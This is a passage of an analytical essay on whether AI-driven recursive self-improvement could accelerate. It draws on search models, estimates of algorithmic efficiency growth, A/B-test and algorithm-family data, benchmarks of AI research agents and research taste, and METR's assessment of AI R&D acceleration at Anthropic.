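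Chess offers a more direct comparison between searching harder and searching differently. When a chess program stays the same, exponentially more computing power lets it look ahead a steadily increasing number of moves, and its rating rises roughly in a straight line. Better programs have gained more than this trend would predict. By Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 on a machine that performed 11.8 billion operations a second, while the later Deep Rybka 3 was rated 3,202, about 500 points higher, with a fifth of the computing power (2.4 billion operations a second).

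This shows that logarithmic returns within one program don't limit what a better program can do, but not that better programs were getting easier to find or that stronger chess programs helped write their successors.

Yudkowsky contrasts evolution with engineering. A mutation that gives a 3 percent advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a sexually reproducing population of 100,000, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. Counting only the variants that each process tries would miss nearly all of this difference. Human intelligence changed how the search worked, and AI might change it again. However, one large improvement in the search method produces only one large jump. Sustained acceleration would require a series of such improvements, arriving quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding better algorithms.

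Yudkowsky doesn't think these cases reveal one general law of growth. He recommends modelling what causes progress in each case and checking the models against the historical record, instead of choosing whichever past growth curve seems most similar to AI.

### A simulation of self-improving search

niplav (2020), in *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, simulated a system that searches for better versions of itself. The possible algorithms are points on a grid, and each point has a value for how intelligent that algorithm is. A method designed for generating artificial mountain landscapes assigns the values, so neighboring algorithms tend to be similar in quality.

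The system starts at a random point, and its computing resources grow by 0.1 percent at every step. Its intelligence is the value of its current point multiplied by these resources. At each step, it first moves to the best adjacent point if that is an improvement. It then examines every point in a surrounding block and moves to the best one. The number of points in this block grows roughly with the square of the system's intelligence.

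niplav ran the simulation once in each of 14 spaces, which had between one and eight dimensions and up to 43 million points. In nine of the runs, intelligence jumped suddenly at least once after the first step. Four runs had one jump, four had two and one had three. In one of them, the second jump made the system about 16 times as intelligent. Jumps seemed to be later, larger and more frequent in bigger spaces and in spaces with more dimensions, although the two jumps in the eight-dimensional space came early and were of medium size.

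These jumps occur because the system can stay stuck on a local peak for a long time while the block it searches slowly widens. When the block includes a higher peak, the system moves there at once, and its greater intelligence lets it search a much larger block at the next step. A search with strong feedback can therefore look stagnant shortly before a large improvement.

The same setup can also stagnate quickly. In one three-dimensional run, the value of the current algorithm rose from 11 to 79, 173 and then 246 in the first four steps. After that, the only growth in the recorded steps was the 0.1 percent growth in resources. By then, the system could look 39 points in each direction in a space only 65 points wide, so it had little left to discover.

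The simulation is weak evidence about real AI, as niplav acknowledges. Real algorithms don't lie on a small grid, and most of them are probably useless, whereas the landscape method gives most points similar values and rarely gives any a value of zero. niplav suggests a lognormal distribution, which would make excellent algorithms much rarer. The simulation also assumes that the searched area grows with the square of intelligence, which builds in strong feedback. Even feedback that strong can produce only a limited burst of progress in a space with a maximum.

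## Does the record of algorithmic progress fit a light tail and stable difficulty?

If algorithmic efficiency, A, has a light tail and every draw comes from the same distribution, exponentially growing research can't keep raising A by a constant percentage each year. We can't observe the tail directly, but we can compare this prediction with how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen.

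### How fast efficiency has grown

Epoch AI's review of software progress collects estimates for language models, mostly for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Two studies find that efficiency triples every year, a third finds a median increase of 16-fold a year, and a fourth finds 6-fold, 10-fold or 20-fold, depending on the method. The reviewer's best guess for training as a whole is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

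The range is wide because laboratories often don't disclose how much compute they use, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. One common method tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of performance. With only a few models, this can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute, which would imply 240-million-fold growth a year. Another method fits a statistical model to compute, performance and release dates. One study of this kind assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill criticized the study, arguing that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

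Even the low estimates rule out a fixed exponential tail in A. With such a tail, A is proportional to ln K, so tripling A requires cubing K, the number of draws. If A tripled every year, a field that had made 1,000 draws would need a billion after one year, 10^27 after two and 10^81 after three, which is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. If efficiency grew by only 50 percent a year, the bottom of one study's error range, the field would still need about 10^34 draws after six years. A normal tail would require even more.

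So at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Efficiency might have a heavy tail, researchers might be searching through a rapidly growing number of combinations, or they might be building on the best algorithm instead of starting afresh. The table shows what must be true under each explanation for A to grow by a constant percentage. The last row assumes that the chance of an improvement and its percentage size stay the same.

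| Explanation | Research needed | Improvements per year | Size of each improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto tail in A | Exponentially growing draws | Constant | Constant percentage |
| Exponential tail in A, with combinations | Exponentially growing ingredients | Rising exponentially | Shrinking percentage |
| Building on the best algorithm | Constant number of draws a year | Constant | Constant percentage |

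All three can produce the same growth. For example, A triples every year if the number of draws doubles every year and the tail is Pareto with an exponent of 0.63. It also triples if the tail is exponential and the number of ingredients triples, or if a team finds 11 or 12 improvements a year that each raise efficiency by 10 percent. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know how much research there was, how many improvements it produced and how large they were.

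A Pareto tail in A is an exponential tail in ln A, so the growth figures are compatible with stable recalcitrance on the log scale, but they are only a weak test of it. Suppose ln A has a normal tail, so that progress in ln A keeps getting harder, and cumulative search grows exponentially from 22,000 draws to 1.2 million. If efficiency was tripling every year at the start, it would still be growing about 2.5-fold a year at the end. The estimates are far too imprecise to detect that slowdown, and at least one comes from a model that assumes exponential growth.

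### Does the number of valuable ideas rise?

Jones's test, described earlier, uses the number of improvements. A Pareto tail implies that the flow of valuable ideas is constant, while a light tail combined with combinatorial search implies that it rises exponentially.

The number of US patents granted to American inventors was about the same in 1915, 1950 and 1985, but it has since risen sharply. In 2019, the patent office granted 390,000 patents, 52 percent of them to foreign inventors. Jones argues that foreign inventions should count because a country's growth depends on the ideas it uses, wherever they come from. In Kortum's model, the rise in patents would imply an eightfold increase in the economic growth rate, which did not happen.

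Changes in patent law affect these counts, so Jones also uses a count by Kelly and colleagues of breakthrough patents, those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Their number rose fourfold between 1900 and 1980 and about eightfold between 1980 and 2002. From 1950 to 2002 it grew by 3.9 percent a year, or 2.0 percent without computers and electronics. Academic publications have grown by 3.3 to 4.4 percent a year since 1970, depending on the database.

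These figures fit a rising flow better than a constant one, but breakthrough patents fell sharply during the Second World War and were fairly flat from 1950 to 1980, even though the economy kept growing. Researchers also publish to advance their careers, so the number of papers can rise even if the number of valuable ideas does not.

Another possible explanation is that there are more separate things to improve. An economy with ten times as many products, each with its own best recipe, would produce ten times as many improvements even if each recipe improved at the constant rate in Kortum's model. Jones reports that patenting rose in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, so new classes can't account for the whole increase. But a single class, such as computing, can come to include many kinds of product.

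A direct test for AI would be to count the changes that improved on the best known way to train AI systems and record how much each one helped. Even this couldn't distinguish a heavy tail from cumulative improvement, since both can produce a constant number of improvements, each of the same percentage size.

### How large are individual improvements?

Technology companies test thousands of small changes to their products by showing each one to some users and comparing their behavior with that of users who see the old version. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analyzes 1,466 such experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, with an average of about 19 million users each. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted.

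Most changes had almost no effect. The middle half of the measured effects fell within a range 0.036 percent wide. But the largest improvement was 1.525 percent, about 24 times the standard deviation of all the results. Normally distributed effects would practically never produce an outlier that large.

Measured effects include chance differences between the two groups of users, so Azevedo and colleagues modeled each result as a true effect plus normally distributed noise. They assumed that true effects follow a Student's t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has a tail that falls as a power of the effect's size. They estimated an exponent of 1.15, so effects ten times as large are only about 14 times as rare. Their assumption ruled out an exactly exponential tail in advance, but a very high exponent would have indicated that the effects were close to normally distributed.

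For two measures of long-term use, the exponents were about 4, so effects ten times as large would be roughly 10,000 times as rare. However, the measured effects varied no more than they would by chance alone, so they contain little information about the true effects.

Bing can adopt every change that helps, so the gains add up. Azevedo and colleagues calculate that testing 20 percent more ideas with the same total number of users would increase the total gain by about 18.5 percent, if the extra ideas were as good as the existing ones. In a search that keeps only the best draw from an exponential tail, increasing the number of draws by 20 percent from 1,466 would raise the best result by only about 2.5 percent. Whether improvements can be combined may therefore matter more for progress than the exact shape of the tail.

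The published version, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020), concludes that companies facing very heavy tails should try many ideas in small tests instead of a few in large ones. A small test can miss minor improvements but still detect the rare large ones that provide most of the value. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence of heavy tails at Facebook and eBay too.

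Azevedo and colleagues warn against extrapolating from Bing even to newer online products. Engineering faults can also create false outliers, although the researchers removed experiments with signs of such faults. AI research also differs from Bing's experiments because two changes that each improve training may not work together, and researchers can rarely test a change on 19 million independent cases. The Bing results make it plausible that software improvements vary enormously in size, but they don't show how the size of improvements changes as a system gets much better.

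Sherry and Thompson cover a longer period in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*. They used 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to trace 128 families of algorithms. The algorithms in a family all solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem than that of earlier algorithms.

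Nearly half of the algorithm families barely improved, while 13 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average. For a problem with a million inputs, the median family improved by 15 percent a year. Progress within a family usually came in large, infrequent steps, whereas computer hardware improved smoothly.

The maximum subarray problem shows how such progress can stop. The task is to find the run of neighboring numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The original method, from 1977, needed on the order of n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Over the next five years, researchers reduced this to n², then n log n and finally n. For a list of a million numbers, these improvements cut the number of steps by factors of roughly a million, 50,000 and 20. No further improvement of this kind is possible because an algorithm has to read every number at least once.

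Difficulty clearly did not stay stable to the end for this problem. Many of the families that never improved may also have started with the best possible algorithm. In the 1970s, 30 percent of known families improved. The share improving per decade fell afterward, perhaps because researchers had found the easier improvements or had turned to approximate methods.

That falling share contrasts with the rising flow in Jones's data, but Sherry and Thompson study algorithms that guarantee an exact answer. Training a neural network has no exact answer, and nobody knows how close current methods are to the best possible ones. So the algorithm families are better evidence that progress can differ greatly between problems than that AI training will soon reach a limit.

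### Progress without new algorithms

The value of a better algorithm can depend on the size of the problem. For algorithms that detect cycles in a sequence, one of the families Sherry and Thompson studied, the total improvement is 16-fold for an input of size 100 but about 4 million-fold for an input of size 100 million. Someone who started working on larger problems would therefore measure a larger gain from the same discoveries.

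Something similar seems to happen in AI. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared a modern transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with an older type called an LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when training used 10^15 computing operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold.

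Most of this advantage comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The other changes the researchers studied contributed little, and their benefits didn't grow with scale.

On these figures, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows roughly in proportion to C^0.44, where C is training compute. If a laboratory increased its training compute fivefold every year, its measured efficiency relative to an LSTM would double every year, even if its researchers found no new algorithms. In the search model, K would stay the same while A kept rising.

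Ignoring the effect of scale can make research look much more productive than it is. Suppose that efficiency triples every year while cumulative research doubles. The return to research, r, appears to be ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. But if larger training runs account for a doubling of efficiency, new research accounts for only the remaining factor of 1.5, and the true r is ln 1.5 / ln 2, or about 0.6. A forecaster using the first figure would predict an explosion from software alone, but with the second, progress would slow down if compute stopped growing.

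Scale also makes it harder to judge how good a draw is. In the search model, every algorithm has one fixed quality, but an algorithm that is worse in small experiments can be better in large ones. Epoch AI suggests that training models to reason would have been a waste of time with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but became very valuable with larger models. Conversely, Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale but not at large scale. A laboratory that tests many ideas in small experiments can therefore still choose the wrong one.

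Gundlach and colleagues' estimate extrapolates a trend by at least five orders of magnitude, because their experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and fewer than 10^17 for LSTMs. They also took the contribution of better data from other research and left out improvements in post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers refine a model's behavior and skills. Their overall estimate is 2.23-fold growth a year, well below the reviewer's best guess of tenfold.

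Better data may explain much of the difference. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient. The two models have fairly similar designs, so it is hard to attribute such a large gain to algorithms alone. Over those years, developers moved from training on largely unfiltered web pages to training on carefully selected text and examples written by other AI models.

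Some of these gains depend on how researchers count compute. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance while using about 3 percent of its training compute. This is a gain of over thirtyfold only if researchers leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Because the method needs an existing model to imitate, a laboratory can't use it alone to reach a level of ability that no existing model has.

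Neither scale nor data fully explains the record. Some studies that try to exclude imitation of larger models and AI-written training data still find very rapid progress. But Epoch AI notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

Money spent on data is also hard to translate into draws. A company can pay experts to write more examples without searching for a new idea. If doubling the number of examples brings a predictable gain, this is more like buying another input, such as compute, than sampling from a tail. Choosing which examples to collect involves search, but the efficiency figures don't separate its effect from that of the extra spending.

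Forecasts of an intelligence explosion that assume efficiency grows threefold a year understate the return to research if efficiency has actually grown tenfold a year, but overstate it if much of the growth came from larger training runs. The Epoch AI reviewer came to think that an explosion driven by software alone was less likely, but still possible.

### What happens when AI systems do the searching

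When AI systems search for better algorithms, experiments can record every attempt, which makes the shape of returns easier to see. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models from 2025 to improve two training procedures. A separate automated system wrote the code for each idea and ran the experiment. Each model proposed 50 or 80 ideas per round, guided by the results of earlier rounds.

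On the task of training a small model to solve math problems, the best procedure raised accuracy from 48.0 to 69.4 percent, slightly above the 68.8 percent achieved by the best student in a Stanford course. On the task of training a small language model quickly, the best procedure cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took less than 2.1 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better procedures over the ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 tended to stop improving early. Human researchers had already found a much faster way to train the language model, so the early plateaus on that task came from how the models searched, not from a lack of better algorithms to find.

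Si and colleagues also tested whether learning from earlier results helps. With the same number of attempts, GPT-5 did significantly better when earlier results guided its search than when it made each attempt independently, from the second batch of 80 ideas onward. This is direct evidence against treating every idea as an independent draw from one fixed distribution.

Learning from results can also narrow the search. When the researchers trained another model, Qwen3-30B, to propose ideas that scored well, its average score rose but its best score did not. Of its 128 ideas for the language-model task, 51 were versions of two simple changes at the start of training, compared with 119 at the end. The model had become better at finding safe improvements, but a search that keeps only the best result depends on rare large ones.

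Newer systems get stuck too. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same AI agent eight times on a programming problem. The runs leveled off at scores between 68.3 and 100.0, and much more compute did not close the gaps. They then asked a language model to compare the approaches in different submissions and used its answers to draw a map. Each run mostly stayed in one region, which they call an "idea basin".

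At intervals, they started four copies of the agent, each with all the files produced so far but none of the earlier conversation, and continued with whichever copy did best. Across 13 research and engineering tasks, this method scored an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for a single long run using the same compute and 0.54 for the best of four separate, shorter runs. On the 11 tasks where they tested each part of the method, clearing the conversation without making copies raised the score from 0.45 to 0.55.

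A plateau can result from the searcher's habit of trying similar ideas as well as from the rarity of better algorithms. An observer who counted 500 variations on one idea as 500 independent draws would conclude that the tail was thinner than it is.

How often a change helps also varies between tasks. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, allowing 100 experiments in each run. One simple agent kept a change only if it improved the result. Its average improvement nearly matched that of the best agent, which explored many branches of ideas. The simple agent ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped but sixth on tasks where they rarely did.

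An agent that started with the simple method and explored several branches after its progress stalled did better than all six. The explanation is tentative because the researchers saw the results before they divided the tasks by how often changes helped. Still, it suggests that no single hazard rate describes all AI research. A laboratory might make rapid progress on problems with many easy improvements while staying stuck on a more important one.

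Zou and colleagues also measured how much of each agent's total improvement came in the second half of a run. The averages ranged from 11 to 32 percent. If gains were proportional to the number of experiments, the figure would be 50 percent. If gains rose with the logarithm of the number of experiments, it would be about 15 percent if progress began at the first experiment, or 30 percent if it began at the tenth. The results are much closer to logarithmic returns than to proportional ones. But many of the tasks use scores with a maximum, such as accuracy, which can level off even if the algorithms keep improving steadily.

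Yang and Cao (2026) used a more suitable scale in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*. They compared four search methods on 12 tasks of improving computer programs' performance, with 500 evaluations in each run. Their scores rise with the logarithm of performance, so scores that formed a straight line against the logarithm of the number of evaluations would be consistent with a Pareto tail in performance.

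The same language model proposed the changes in every case, but the curves differed greatly on harder tasks. One method often improved quickly and then leveled off, while others started slowly and later caught up or overtook it. No method was best on every task. A curve's shape therefore depends on how the system searches, so we can't infer the tail of the distribution of algorithms directly from it.

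Even if every draw were independent, a search of this length would provide little evidence about whether difficulty is stable. With an exponential tail, going from 50 to 500 draws raises the expected best result by about as much as going from 5 to 50. With a normal tail, the second tenfold increase raises it by about 27 percent less than the first. Luck could easily hide that difference in a single run, so researchers would need many runs to detect it.

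The far tail is even harder to assess. The best of 500 independent draws is typically about a one-in-500 result, but progress at a large laboratory might depend on one-in-a-million results. In the earlier example, one candidate in 1,000 comes from a more promising group, which eventually doubles the rate of progress. A search of 500 draws would have a 61 percent chance of including no candidates from that group.

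## Is AI raising search efficiency fast enough today?

Even a long series of experiments may not reveal how rare much better algorithms are. But we don't need to measure that separately to judge whether self-improvement can accelerate. Acceleration depends on how much each gain in capability speeds up the search, compared with how much harder it makes the next gain to find. Researchers have tried to estimate this balance from the record of AI research as a whole.

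### Returns in the historical record

The return to research, r, is one such estimate, with a threshold of 1 in the simplest case. In 2024, Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software, including computer chess, at about 0.8, and computer vision, at about 1.4. The chess estimate used unusually detailed data from the Stockfish program. In 2025, researchers at Forethought adjusted the vision figure both up and down to reach a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

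If researchers don't duplicate one another's work, that range includes both slowing and accelerating progress. With an r of 0.4, each doubling of efficiency takes 2.8 times as long as the one before. With an r of 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the one before, and with an r of 3.6 it takes 39 percent less.

The estimates are uncertain partly because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains, researchers usually calculate it as the improvement that growth in training compute doesn't account for, much as economists calculate productivity growth. Any mistake in the compute figures therefore changes the estimate of r, and better training data can look like better algorithms. Research effort is hard to measure too, because the available headcounts cover a laboratory's whole staff, not just its researchers.

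The underlying model may also be wrong. It assumes that a better algorithm gives the same percentage gain at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains grow with training compute. The historical record also contains little evidence about how much a more capable AI system would add, because people did nearly all the research in it.

### The 15 percent threshold

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats AI's contribution as a separate quantity and divides the feedback loop into three links: research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, efficiency raises capability, and capability raises research effort. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its result rises when its cause rises 1 percent. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1.

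The first elasticity is the return to research. The paper takes efficiency to have tripled every year before AI agents did much research, while the number of researchers and the compute for experiments also roughly tripled. That makes r equal to ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. The second elasticity, on the e^ECI scale from the Epoch Capabilities Index, is about 6.5. The condition is then

1 × 6.5 × (elasticity of research effort to capability) > 1

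so the third elasticity has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. In other words, each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from one to the other made its research 15 percent more productive.

The paper's rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made software engineers faster. In March 2026, according to The Decoder, Anthropic asked 130 employees how much a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, increased their output, and the median answer was fourfold. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is ln 4 / 16, or about 9 percent per point.

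Fourfold is probably too high, as Anthropic acknowledges. It also reported that its developers were producing eight times as much code, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." In a note on that figure, METR (2026) calculates that eight times as much code of the same quality implies that researchers' total output has more than doubled. For instance, if coding took half of a researcher's time and output depends equally on coding and other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Technical workers in a separate METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold.

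The table spreads each of these gains over the same 16 points. The last column multiplies the gain per point by 6.5 to give the strength of the whole loop, which has to exceed 1.

| Gain in research productivity | Basis | Gain per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | METR survey, low end | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2-fold | METR survey, high end | 4% | 0.28 |
| 2.8-fold | Eight times as much code, half of time spent coding | 6.5% | 0.42 |
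| 4-fold | Median answer at Anthropic | 9% | 0.56 |
| 8-fold | If research rose as much as code | 13% | 0.84 |
| 11.7-fold | Gain needed to reach the threshold | 15% | 1 |

The writer Ramez Naam, a skeptic, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. On the table's scale, that shortfall corresponds to a productivity gain of about 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold, which overlaps with the lower part of METR's survey range. Respondents told METR (2026) that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. If the index rose by 14 points over that year, the gain was about 3 percent per point, a fifth of what the loop needs, which is consistent with the low end of Naam's estimate. However, the survey covered technical workers in general, and staff at a leading laboratory may use AI more heavily and have stronger models.

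The threshold also depends on r. If efficiency was growing tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's reviewer thought most likely, while research effort tripled, r would be 2.1 and each point would have to add only about 7 percent. The paper's 9 percent would then be enough. If efficiency was growing 2.2-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, r would be about 0.7 and each point would have to add 21 percent. Uncertainty about past progress is therefore enough by itself to reverse the conclusion.

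An average over 16 points can also hide a rise. If the gain per point climbed steadily from 2 percent to 16 percent over the period, the average would still be 9 percent, but the most recent gain would already be above the threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers some rise likely, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. It also cites a comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude models from 2025. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold in six months, though the benefit may have grown much less.

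Even a loop above the threshold might speed up only what the paper calls narrow capabilities, which help AI systems optimize algorithms, and not the broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy. Suppose that after each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, efficiency grows 10 percent faster, but each percentage gain adds 20 percent less to broad capabilities. Efficiency then accelerates while growth in broad capabilities slows. Broad capabilities could keep pace with efficiency again if, for example, an AI system that was optimizing for benchmarks discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples.

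### Better experiments from the same compute

The paper leaves research taste to later work, and a benchmark published the following month measures part of it. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI systems design experiments and interpret the results when someone else has chosen the problem. Their eight AI research tasks covered subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Each participant had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. Participants only proposed experiments, and the same coding agent wrote and ran the code for everyone, so differences in programming skill didn't affect the results.

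Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They compared how much compute people and models needed to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Among the leading models at each point, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3.0 months since, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.0 months.

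In the search model, this measures search efficiency, which has recently been doubling every three months, or growing sixteenfold a year. But a steady doubling time means exponential growth, which produces equal capability gains each year if the tail is exponential. The three-month figure alone doesn't show that search efficiency is growing super-exponentially.

The drop in doubling time from 14 months to 3 is different because it raises the growth rate. Suppose compute for experiments triples every year. Search would then grow 48-fold a year, compared with about 5.4-fold under the old trend. With an exponential tail, capability would soon be rising about 2.3 times as fast as before and then stay at that pace. Progress would keep accelerating only if the doubling time kept getting shorter.

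Final scores have improved much more slowly. Leading models' performance after the full 40 hours doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear change in December 2025. Diminishing returns can explain the difference. A model that becomes twice as efficient gets about as far in 40 hours as it previously would have in 80, and the second 40 hours may add little.

For a feedback loop, how fast taste grows with capability matters more than how fast it grows over time. Before December 2025, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and since then it has doubled with every 4.6. Its growth per point therefore rose from about 4 percent to 15 percent. This is the strongest evidence that AI's contribution to research is growing relative to its capability, and the newer figure is almost exactly the threshold from the previous calculation.

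Taste multiplies only the experimental part of research, though. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore weight it by the share of research spending that goes to experiments. They add the effect of better AI researchers, weighted by the share that goes to running them:

γ × (share spent on AI researchers) + 0.151 × (share spent on experiments) > 0.154

Here γ is the proportional gain, per ECI point, in the research work that AI systems do with a given amount of computing power. Existing estimates of γ are between 0.15 and 0.3. Without the gain in taste, even a γ of 0.3 would be too low unless more than half of all research spending went to running AI researchers.

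Suppose γ is 0.25. If AI does all the research and spending is divided equally between AI researchers and experiments, the left-hand side is 0.20 and acceleration sustains itself. If human researchers, AI researchers and experiments each receive a third of spending, the left-hand side is only 0.13, which is too low to sustain acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn find that a fully automated laboratory meets the condition for almost any division of spending when γ is above about 0.21. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, no γ in the estimated range is high enough once experiments take more than about 30 percent.

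Today's laboratories are not fully automated, so this calculation describes a possible future loop. It also assumes that taste improves as fast in frontier research as it does on eight small tasks, and that the estimates of γ don't already include taste. Jaffe and Sherburn made a similar substitution in the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model in which better taste alone can make research speed up faster and faster. The substitution raised the share of simulations in which this happens from 51 to 88 percent. They describe both exercises as naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

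The tasks favor the models, partly because every task has a quick, reliable score, which frontier research usually lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks a drop of that size could be due to chance. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. The best human submissions contained no entirely new components either, so these tasks may not require them.

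On the other hand, an Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run, and a larger budget would probably have improved the model's results. Laboratories may not yet be training models specifically for taste. If they start to, taste could improve faster than the past trend suggests.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 trying to measure how much AI speeds up a whole laboratory, which a benchmark can't show. They had access to internal data on unreleased models, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

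The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure is only 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

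Because the index is close to a log-efficiency scale, a doubling of its growth rate is real acceleration, not just steady exponential growth. But AI is not the only possible cause. Laboratories also add computing power and staff, and they sometimes discover better methods without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Growing compute contributed to progress both before and after it.

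It is harder to separate the effects of AI from those of more staff and better methods. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though it considers this very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. METR saw Anthropic's headcount data, but outsiders can't calculate from the published evidence how much new staff contributed.

The cause of a speed-up matters because a new approach can almost double the rate of progress without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error.

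If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, progress would have been 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and AI raised it to 2 times. In the search model, feedback below the threshold eventually multiplies the rate of progress by 1/(1 − c/h), where c/h is the strength of the loop. Raising the rate from 1.2 to 2 requires a strength of only 0.4. A fourfold productivity gain implies a strength of 0.56, which would eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast. METR's finding is therefore consistent with a loop well below the threshold, but also with a stronger one whose effects have only begun to appear.

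Staff give much higher figures for their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A 12-fold gain over 16 ECI points would roughly reach the threshold, but the internal model is more capable than Opus 4.8, so the gain is spread over more than 16 points. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

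In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that data on unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, although that explanation could fit the public models alone. Including the unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Even so, one year of faster progress can't show whether the rate will keep rising or level off.

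METR gives reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The index mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so broader abilities may have improved less, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated growth in AI's practical effects.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR had to let Anthropic remove confidential information, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research. He defended the redactions by arguing that details of what drives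 the speed-up could help others go faster.

### More copies and more experiments

Even if each new model is a better researcher, a laboratory may struggle to speed up progress by running many copies of it, because copies of the same model tend to have similar ideas. If search speed rises only with the square root of the number of copies, a hundred times as many copies make search ten times as fast.

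Returns diminish even if the copies never duplicate one another's work. At the average costs in TasteVal, 32 runs of Opus 5.5 cost as much as one run by an expert. If the quality of the results is normally distributed, the best of 32 runs is on average about 2.1 standard deviations better than a typical one. Multiplying the number of runs by 32 again, to about a thousand, adds only another 1.2 standard deviations.

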